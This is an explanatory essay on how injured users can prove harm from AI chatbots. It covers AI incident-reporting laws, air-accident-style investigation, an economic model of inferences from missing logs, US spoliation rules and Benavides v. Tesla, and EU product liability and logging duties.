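California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed at much larger disasters. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. Neither definition would normally cover a single wrong dose or a false police tip that hurt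 nobody.

Members of the public can report critical incidents to the same office, so an injured user can in principle submit evidence. But the law doesn't guarantee her an investigation, and it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A shorter deadline would help the authorities secure evidence, but the 72 hours cannot start until somebody finds the problem. Anthropic did not notice one incident for about seven months.

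An Illinois law, SB 315, addresses that weakness more directly. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor may find incidents that the company missed or chose not to report. The dosage user's evidence might also help an auditor notice a failing complaints process. But the audits cover a company's general safety practices, so she could not rely on one to learn why she received 40 mg.

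### How air accident investigators do it

Air accident investigation separates finding the cause from deciding who pays. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally investigates to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of the flight recorders and writes the final report. The airline and the manufacturer can take part because their engineers understand the aircraft, but they don't choose the questions or edit the findings.

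Injured passengers and their families have a limited role in an NTSB investigation. Claimants and their lawyers cannot join as parties, but the board briefs families and publishes a docket of factual evidence that anyone can read. American law bars the board's conclusions about the cause from being used in a damages suit, although courts generally admit its investigators' factual reports. Families can therefore use facts they could not have gathered themselves, but they must still argue their own case.

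A similar body for AI could investigate a suspected pattern of dangerous medical advice. It would copy the logs, preserve the model, and have the developer's engineers explain how the system works. It would then publish its factual findings without users' names or private messages. The user in the dosage case could submit her screenshot to the investigation and later use the published error rate as evidence in court.

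Such a body could take only serious cases or clusters of similar complaints, since it could not investigate every wrong answer. It would also need the evidence to have been kept. Regulators require airlines to carry flight recorders, but an AI investigator who started work three months after a conversation might find that the developer had already deleted the log and retired the model.

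## When the log is missing or withheld

A developer that produces no log may have deleted it on schedule, lost it by accident, or read it and decided to withhold it. A court usually can't tell which, but it can still draw a conclusion from the failure to produce one. The strength of that conclusion depends on how likely it is that a log exists.

### What a court can infer from silence

Suppose the log of the dosage exchange would show the developer's degree of fault as 0, 1, 2 or 3, with each score equally likely. The developer knows the score and can't forge a log. The court sets damages according to its best estimate of the score.

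If everyone knows that the log exists, silence protects almost no developer. Suppose logs are equally likely to score 0, 1, 2 or 3, with higher scores worse for the developer. If every developer stayed silent, the court would estimate the average, 1.5, so developers with a 0 or a 1 would do better to disclose. Only those with a 2 or a 3 would then stay silent, and the court's estimate would rise to 2.5. Developers with a 2 would now do better to disclose as well, so the court could infer that any developer still silent has a 3. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

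The argument weakens if there is an even chance that no log exists. In 800 such disputes, 400 developers have no log, and their fault scores average 1.5. The other 400 have logs, with 100 developers at each score from 0 to 3. Those with a 0 or a 1 disclose their logs, which leaves 600 silent developers. Their scores add up to 1,100, made up of 600 for those with no log, 200 for those with a 2 and 300 for those with a 3. The court's best estimate of a silent developer's fault is therefore 1,100/600, or about 1.83. A developer with a 2 gains slightly by staying silent, and one with a 3 gains a lot.

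| Chance that no log exists | Who hides a log | Court's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Only a 3 | 3.00 |
| 10% | Only a 3 | 2.54 |
| 50% | A 2 or a 3 | 1.83 |
| 90% | A 2 or a 3 | 1.55 |

The argument for a duty to keep logs is that the more often developers have a log, the less a guilty one can gain by pretending to have none. But the duty makes things worse for the few who lose a log innocently. A developer without a log pays for a third of a point more fault than the average when half of all logs are missing, and for over a full point more when only a tenth are missing.

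The court must also be willing to draw the inference. If it finds for the developer whenever the user can't prove her case, a developer that stays silent does as well as one that discloses a score of 0, so no developer with a higher score will disclose. The ordinary burden of proof can have this effect, but the tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada avoided it by accepting his figure for the fare when the airline supplied none.

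### Lost records in American courts

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party has lost. It applies to the developer's log only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The developer should have kept the log because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one.
- It lost the log because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it.
- Nothing else can restore or replace the log.

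If the loss has damaged the user's case, the court can order only what is needed to repair the damage. It might let her tell the jury about the missing log. The court must find that the developer acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation" before it can presume that the log was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the developer. One U.S. District Court applying the rule set the standard of proof at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely true than not.

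The committee that drafted the current rule explained that carelessness is not enough because a record lost through negligence could have helped either side. In the silence example, if developers lose logs at random, those without one have an average score of 1.5, so the court has no reason to assume a 3. But the rule requires a user who has never seen the developer's systems to prove what somebody there intended.

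The timing of a deletion matters a great deal. The duties to preserve data "do not demand perfection", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016), and they depend on whether the party should have anticipated litigation. If the developer deletes the dosage conversation on its normal schedule before anyone complains, Rule 37(e) will probably not help the user. The rule is much more likely to help her if the developer deletes it after she has written to say that the reply poisoned her. In *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020), a case between two self-driving car companies, the same court imposed the severest sanctions on a defendant that had left automatic email deletion running during the lawsuit and moved its staff to disappearing messages.

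Rule 37(e) does not apply to a log that the developer still has. If the developer defies a court order to produce the log, Rule 37(b) lets the court impose a similar range of penalties, from paying the other side's costs to losing the case. The user must first know enough about the log to get that order.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla had the log all along but told the plaintiffs it did not. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a set of features that help with steering and speed. He had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped when the car went through a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot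 was defective.

They wanted what Tesla calls a snapshot, a package of data that the car compiles after a crash. Tesla can use it to make an "augmented video" of what the car's software detected and how it responded. The engineer Philip Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a Tesla in a crash "phones home", sending the company some of its operating data.

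*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla responded when the plaintiffs asked for the snapshot in May 2023. Tesla found some diagnostic logs and video from the forward camera. It searched its index for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and found neither. It concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024, it told a magistrate judge that it had already handed over all the data it had.

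The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's own computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that he strongly opposed Tesla's suggestion to switch on the Autopilot computer. Starting it could have triggered a software update that overwrote the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the data, marked for deletion, and a confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. He then used the data to make the video himself.

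Tesla admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers from the start. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The plaintiffs believed Tesla had hidden the data. A Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla also found evidence contradicting a technician's testimony that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer during a 2019 police inspection, and withdrew that testimony.

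Judge Beth Bloom ruled in April 2025 that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She refused the plaintiffs' requests to decide the case in their favour or at least treat Autopilot as defective. Under Rule 37(b), she ordered Tesla to pay the costs of obtaining and testing the data, including lawyers' and experts' fees. She noted that the plaintiffs had the evidence three months before trial, so the delay had not damaged the substance of their case. They had it in time largely because their own expert had found it. If the Highway Patrol had scrapped the computers, the plaintiffs would have gone to trial without the snapshot, and perhaps without knowing that Tesla had it.

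In a separate case, another Florida judge was much harsher, finding in October 2025 that Tesla had acted with "deliberate disregard" of two discovery orders from 2023 (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had said that it could not locate certain internal records, then produced 123,000 pages of those records and related material four days before a hearing. According to Electrek, the judge found Tesla's explanation "not credible", partly because its own witness testified that employees could find the records by clicking on links. A court can infer intent from evidence like that more readily than from a failed search of a complicated index, which may be an honest mistake.

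### What the recovered data proved

Both sides in *Benavides* claimed the snapshot helped them. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 mph is roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, almost four seconds away. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that the car also detected a stop sign and the edge of the road, but gave no audible alert and never applied its emergency brakes.

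The plaintiffs took this to mean that the software had recognised the danger and failed to warn the driver. Smith told the jury that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and called the data "amazingly helpful" to Tesla. If he was sincere, Tesla's silence doesn't fit the model, in which a developer reads its log and hides a bad score, because a company that can't find its log doesn't know whether the contents would hurt its case.

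In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million out of $129 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The jury may have drawn the inference that Judge Bloom had declined to draw. In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data. After hearing them, Bloom decided that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla objected that its behaviour after the crash could not make the car's design more or less defective. It also quoted Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, who had told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Cummings was not in the jury room, so her remark is weak evidence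 of what the jurors thought. Still, it suggests that a company that withholds a log may have to pay much more than the other side's costs.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to less than $130 million. Business groups also filed a brief, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July.

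### Why a chatbot user has no such device

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* got the data because a second copy existed on a device that Tesla did not control. A hosted chatbot runs on a computer in a data centre, where police cannot simply collect it as they might a device at the roadside. The user's phone or laptop may hold some of the transcript, but the system prompt, the filter scores and the random seed normally never reach it, so a hacker could not recover them from it.

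Even cars may be becoming more like hosted chatbots, where the company controls access to the logs. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data if a similar crash happened today.

The confirmation that Tesla's server sent to the car was itself proof that the company had received the snapshot. A developer could give chatbot users similar proof by automatically sending a signed receipt with each reply, listing the records it had stored and the date it planned to delete each one. The receipt would not reveal a filter score, but the developer could not later deny that the score had existed. In the silence example, this would move the dispute from the third row of the table to the first.

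### The new European presumptions

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets courts count a company's failure to disclose evidence against it, without proof that the company meant to hide anything. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

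Under Article 9, a user who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present technical evidence in an easily understandable form. The developer can ask for the user's evidence in return, so she may have to hand over the rest of her conversation.

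If the developer fails to disclose what Article 9 requires, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. This comes close to treating a silent developer as a 3. Two other presumptions could help the user:

- If she proves that the product was defective, and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

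The developer can rebut all of these. It might show, for example, that her illness came from a different medicine.

The words "at its disposal" allow the problem in the silence example, because a developer that deleted the log before the dispute no longer has it to disclose. The presumption for failing to disclose might then not apply, and the user would have to argue that the missing log helps make her case excessively difficult. The directive sets no test for deciding whether a company has really lost a record, and judges in different countries may demand different amounts of proof.

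A user would also have to show that the directive covers a wrong answer from a chatbot. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), under the old directive, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice for about three hours had a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot reply recommending 40 mg instead of 4 mg does not make the chatbot defective either. The user's best answer is that the developer's software generated the dose, so the defect is in the software, whereas a columnist wrote the horseradish advice. No court has settled whether the directive covers wrong answers from chatbots.

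A model released in November 2026 would normally fall under the old law, which has neither the disclosure order nor the new presumptions. But a substantial modification after the deadline, including one made by a software update, can bring the product under the new law. The user may therefore need to know which version answered her before she can tell whether she has a right to disclosure.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to have in place by 9 December 2026. They have moved at different speeds, and the German cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. A user should check that her country's law is in force before relying on it. If the law is late, she cannot use the directive directly against a private company, but her court must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as it can.

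The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. It would not cover money that an AI agent spent on a purchase nobody authorised. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped with such claims. It would have let courts in fault-based cases order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and presume a breach of duty if the company refused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups and some governments had argued that it duplicated other EU laws. Supporters replied that without it, victims would face different rules in each country.

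### How long European law requires logs to exist

A court can order disclosure of a log only if someone has kept it. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise.

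Like the reporting duty in Article 73, these duties would seldom apply to the dosage chatbot. The Act also doesn't require every log to contain the full conversation. Because the high-risk rules were postponed, the logging duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The laws on reporting serious incidents don't guarantee that logs are kept, because a company may not discover an incident until the logs are gone.

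Even for a high-risk system, the six months for which a provider must keep the log is short compared with the time people have to sue. The Product Liability Directive gives victims three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. If a medical system gives a wrong dose on 1 March, its provider could lawfully delete the log in September, but the patient could still sue more than two years later.

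### Objections to keeping more logs

Storage costs are a weak objection to keeping transcripts but a stronger one to keeping detailed technical records. Suppose a service sends a billion replies a day, each exchange takes up 5 KB, and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. Six months of transcripts would fill 900 terabytes and cost about $18,000 a month, which is trivial for a company of that size. Saving the model's scores for each token, at the 1 KB per token that Guo and colleagues estimate, would cost about 100 times as much if replies averaged 500 tokens. A legal duty to keep records should therefore specify which ones, rather than require all of them.

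Privacy is the more serious objection to keeping logs. Hackers can steal a stored conversation, employees can read it, and lawyers in an unrelated case can ask for it. Critics of the court order to preserve deleted ChatGPT chats pointed out that almost none of the people whose words a developer keeps will ever make a complaint. The GDPR also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

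A developer could reduce the privacy risk by deleting the text of conversations sooner than other records. It could keep the model version, the settings, the filter's decision and a hash of the conversation for several years, because these reveal much less than the text does. Once the text was deleted, a user who had not saved her own copy would have no record of what the chatbot told her. Some users would accept that for the sake of privacy, and a developer could let them choose.

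Developers also object that courts might punish them for deleting chats as they promised. OpenAI schedules chats that users delete for erasure within 30 days because users expect it to. If a court counted every missing chat against the developer, a user could delete a conversation that hurt her case and benefit from its absence.

The silence example suggests that a court should return to an estimate of 1.5 if it can verify that a fixed schedule deleted the log, because such a schedule removes good and bad logs alike. The developer could let the court verify this by recording the time of each deletion, what triggered it and a hash of what was deleted. Silence should count heavily against a company that deleted the log after receiving a complaint, or whose staff manually deleted a chat that the schedule would have kept.

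A company that expected its logs to be damaging could set a schedule that deleted all of them after a day, and no single deletion would look suspicious. A legal minimum retention period would prevent this. It would also protect honest developers, because a company that deleted a log after the required period could show that it had complied with the law. The man with bromide poisoning reached hospital after three months, so a six-month minimum would probably have preserved the advice he received, but it would not help someone whose illness took a year to appear.
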